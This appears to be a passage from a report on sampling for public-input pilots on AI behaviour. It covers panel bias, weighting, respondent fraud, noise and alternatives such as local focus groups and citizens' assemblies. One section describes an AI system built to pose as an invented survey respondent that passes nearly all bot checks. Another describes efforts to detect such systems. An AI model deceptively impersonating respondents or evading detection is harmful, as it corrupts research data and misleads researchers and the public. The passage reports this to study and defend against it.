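Panels also differ from one another. According to EMI's *Everyone's using generative AI*, the share of people using ChatGPT ranged from 26% in one panel to 55% in another. EMI is a market-research firm that recommends blending panels, so it has an interest in the finding. Still, a team that changes supplier between two rounds could mistake a difference between panels for a change in public opinion.

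### What weighting on AI use can repair

Weighting is the obvious remedy for a sample with too many AI users. Suppose 64% of a sample has used a chatbot but only 34% of the public has, and a rule has 80% support among users and 50% among everyone else. The unweighted result is 69%. Weighting the users down to 34% gives 60%, but 1,000 participants then provide only as much information as about 720 would in a sample that needed no weighting. That loss is worth accepting if people on the panel who have never used a chatbot think like non-users outside it.

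Panel members who don't use ChatGPT may not represent non-users outside the panel. Someone who answers online surveys every week but avoids ChatGPT has probably made a choice, while many people outside the panel never came across it. Pauketat and colleagues tried to explain the gaps between their Prolific sample and a second sample by age, sex, income, politics and contact with AI. Together, these factors explained about 4% of the gap in moral concern about AI. Prolific members' characteristics predicted that they would feel more threatened by AI than the other sample, but they felt less threatened, so adjusting for those characteristics would have widened that gap.

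The French results also suggest that weighting on internet use would leave much of the bias, since panel members differed from people who went online just as often. A team could weight by skill instead, such as whether people can fill in an official form online, but it would need a good national survey with the same question.

Weighting by attitude to AI, as Konya and colleagues did, seems more promising because it targets the difference that OpenAI reported. It still needs target figures from a probability survey, and these can go out of date quickly. Pew's figure for ChatGPT use rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in February 2026, although a change in the question may explain part of the increase.

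A sample that matches the population on each trait separately can still underrepresent people with certain combinations of traits. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 19% use ChatGPT. A sample might have the right shares of older people and ChatGPT users, even though nearly all of its older members use ChatGPT. Weighting by age and ChatGPT use together would correct this, but only if the sample includes enough older people who don't use ChatGPT.

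### Participants who are not who they claim to be

The calculations so far assume that each answer comes from a real person who meant it. Panels pay for answers, which gives people a reason to invent them. Quotas can make this worse, because when a study is full except for Hispanic men, someone who wants the fee can claim to be one. A probability survey is less exposed to this problem because the researchers choose whom to contact.

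In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) showed that AI could do the same thing without human effort. He built a system that answered surveys as an invented person, with consistent details and a suitable writing style. It passed nearly all the standard checks for bots and careless respondents. He also calculated that a few dozen fake answers or fewer could have changed which candidate was ahead in national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential election, which had about 1,600 respondents each.

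A rule that requires support in every group is easier to manipulate than one based on a national total. Suppose 780 of 1,000 participants support a policy, including 70 of the 100 in the least supportive group. If ten fake members of that group voted no, total support would fall only from 78% to 77%, but support in the group would fall from 70% to 64%. That is below the 66% minimum that Konya and colleagues set in their study of mental health.

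Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are already answering surveys in large numbers. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as automated, but no more than 1% on any other platform. Most of the flagged answers were poor and seemed to come from old-fashioned bots. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that on seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person.

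According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the more reassuring study and created the detection tool it used. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the tool. The two studies used different tests, so it will be hard to tell which is more accurate until somebody applies both tests to the same respondents.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a fake account on a well-run panel, which tracks its members' identities, devices and behaviour over time. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Rothschild and colleagues also distinguish autonomous AI systems from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers.

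For the pilots, the second practice, participants using AI to write their answers, is the more likely problem. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Collective Dialogues and Generative Social Choice both built their results from free-text answers. If participants ask ChatGPT what it should be allowed to say, the team ends up reporting the model's output as public opinion.

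Prolific requires members to send a live video selfie from time to time, with one hour's notice, and compares it with their identity document. This makes fake accounts harder to run but does not stop a real member from pasting in a chatbot's answers. In February 2026, the company also launched a check for automated respondents, described in Prolific's *Authenticity checks*. Retraction Watch reports that the check flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and none of the 124 completed by humans. With so few human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 2%, and an AI system designed to evade the check might get past it.

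Ordinary human fraud may be more common than either kind of AI use. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey accounts, in which apparent bots turn out to be paid workers abroad who speak little English. DeLuca, in slides for CloudResearch, reports that 18% to 32% of respondents on three platforms were problematic or fraudulent. CloudResearch sells fraud protection, so independent figures would be more convincing.

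Researchers can also screen people in a short first study and invite only the careful ones back, as Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*. This improves the answers but may make the sample less like the public, because careful respondents probably differ from other people in other ways too.

### Did opinion really change from day to day?

Many teams found that public opinion changed "even day-to-day", but OpenAI did not say how large the changes were. Some were probably due to chance.

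Suppose exactly half the public supports a rule on both Monday and Tuesday, and a team asks 250 randomly chosen people each day. The two results will differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time, and by about nine points or more one time in twenty. A team that tracks 40 statements should expect about two differences that large even if nobody has changed their mind.

Votes on individual statements are much noisier. In Collective Dialogues, each answer received at most about 20 votes. Two sets of 20 votes would have to differ by about 31 percentage points before a team could be reasonably confident that opinion had changed.

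When a panel study fills within hours, its launch time can also affect the result. People who take a study at ten on a Tuesday morning are probably less likely to have office jobs than people who take it on Sunday evening.

Americans' awareness of AI has changed gradually. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which draws on a large probability survey, reports that the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, less than one point a month. It was 48% in February 2026, after a small change in the wording. Opinions can change faster than awareness, especially after a scandal, but this trend gives no reason to expect large daily swings.

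Some of the changes may still have been real. The Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI, so an hour of discussion can change minds. And few people have a settled opinion on whether a chatbot should mention a possible pregnancy, so someone who makes up an answer on the spot may well give a different one the next day.

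A team could distinguish these explanations by surveying two separate samples on the same day and surveying one of them again a week later. The difference between the two samples' answers on the first day would show how much variation comes from recruitment and chance. The repeat survey would show how many people had changed their answers.

### The case for smaller, local participation

Moats and Ganguly, in a review subtitled *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, raise objections that better sampling would not resolve. They argue that OpenAI and most of the teams too readily assumed that participation must work for large numbers of people, concern one general-purpose model, follow one format, and produce abstract principles that a representative public agrees on.

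The format can exclude arguments even when the participants are representative. Moats and Ganguly give the example of British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, which required certain kinds of evidence. Activists who wanted to argue that nuclear power was a bad investment were confined to arguing about safety. Similarly, a perfectly representative sample of Americans voting on how a chatbot should discuss vaccines cannot say that they would rather not have the chatbot in schools.

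Moats and Ganguly tried a different approach, an informal focus group with teachers in Kolkata, India, whom they found through personal contacts. The teachers asked ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected them to object to Western examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox, but the teachers didn't mind. When ChatGPT replaced the fox with Durga Puja, a local festival, the teachers laughed, and the researchers could not tell whether they were charmed or found the attempt clumsy. One teacher worried that if ChatGPT gave teachers across the country similar questions, students could learn to predict the quiz.

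A survey about cultural bias would have missed that concern, because the researchers would have written the questions before they knew about it. But one remark in one group of acquaintances doesn't show how many teachers share the concern. Once researchers knew to ask about it, they could find out by surveying 1,000 teachers.

Moats and Ganguly also object that small groups remain small in a representative sample. A community that makes up 1% of the public gets about ten places out of 1,000, and the rest of the panel can outvote it every time. They suggest that communities could choose their own representatives or jointly own smaller models built for their needs. Both ideas would give people more power than a panel vote does, but they also raise new problems of representation. A teachers' union may not speak for all teachers, and someone has to decide which communities to include.

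Moats and Ganguly acknowledge that scale and open discussion are compatible to some extent. They propose asking people to describe problems they have had with AI and then to vote on which ones they recognise. A team could do that with Polis or Remesh and a paid panel.

### What panels do well

A panel can supply hundreds of people within days, and it was the easiest method to fit into a fourteen-week programme. It is also cheap if the answers are good. Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, estimates that a respondent who meets a high quality standard costs $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to many panels, because researchers there have to discard so many answers.

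Panels are also well suited to experiments. If a team randomly assigns panel members to two voting rules, both groups will have roughly the same surplus of optimists. If optimists rate every process one point higher than other people do, their surplus raises both averages by about the same amount and doesn't change the difference between the rules. Druckman and colleagues report that experiments on volunteers often find effects in the same direction as experiments on probability samples, though the size of the effects is less reliable.

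The measured effect can also have the wrong direction if it depends on the trait that is out of balance in the panel. For example, an AI moderator might raise satisfaction by one point among optimists and lower it by one point among sceptics. It would then raise average satisfaction by 0.4 points in a sample with 70% optimists, but lower it by 0.2 points in a public with 40% optimists. People's attitude to AI probably affects their reactions to a square-root voting rule less than their reactions to an AI moderator, so it is safer to use a panel to compare voting rules than to compare moderators.

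### Random selection, refusals and cost

Probability panels invite people at random, by post or in person, and those without internet access can usually answer by telephone or on paper. *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025) finds the data markedly better than data from opt-in panels, and fake respondents can't sign up, but these panels cost significantly more.

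Most people who receive an invitation still don't take part. Pew Research Center reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for its 2026 survey on AI, which accounts for everyone who refused to join the panel or later dropped out. Researchers know each address's chance of selection but not the chance that the person living there will join (Pew Research Center, 2023). Response rates have fallen even for face-to-face surveys. Druckman and colleagues report that the rate for the General Social Survey, a major American survey, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024.

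Refusals bias a result only if they are related to the opinion being measured, as they sometimes are. The American National Election Studies, another probability survey, missed the 2024 presidential vote by about 5.7 points, partly because Trump supporters were less willing to take part. Opt-in samples estimated that vote as well or better. For opinions on AI, probability panels have an advantage because people join them before they know they will be asked about AI. Prolific members can pick an AI study from a list because the subject appeals to them.

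Citizens' assemblies take far more of people's time than surveys do, so refusal is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the organisers of a 100-seat assembly want 300 volunteers to choose from. If 3% of the people invited accept, the organisers have to send 10,000 invitations. They can ask every volunteer about their attitude to AI and then draw a group with the same share of worried people as a national survey found, but they can't include anyone who ignored the invitation.

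The meetings would probably cost more than the invitations. If travel, hotels, childcare and pay came to $1,000 per person, 100 members would use up a whole OpenAI grant. The members would have time to question experts and change their minds, but their votes would not measure public opinion precisely. Even if nobody refused to take part, a vote of 100 randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of about ten points. Moats and Ganguly add that assemblies can favour people who often take part in such exercises or who talk the loudest.

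A team can use different kinds of sample in different rounds. The first two rounds of Collective Dialogues were meant to collect ideas and objections, and Prolific was adequate for that, as long as somebody also sought out people worried about AI. Only the final vote produced the figures that the team and OpenAI presented as public support. Holding that vote on a probability panel would have cost more but given a better estimate of how many Americans agreed.
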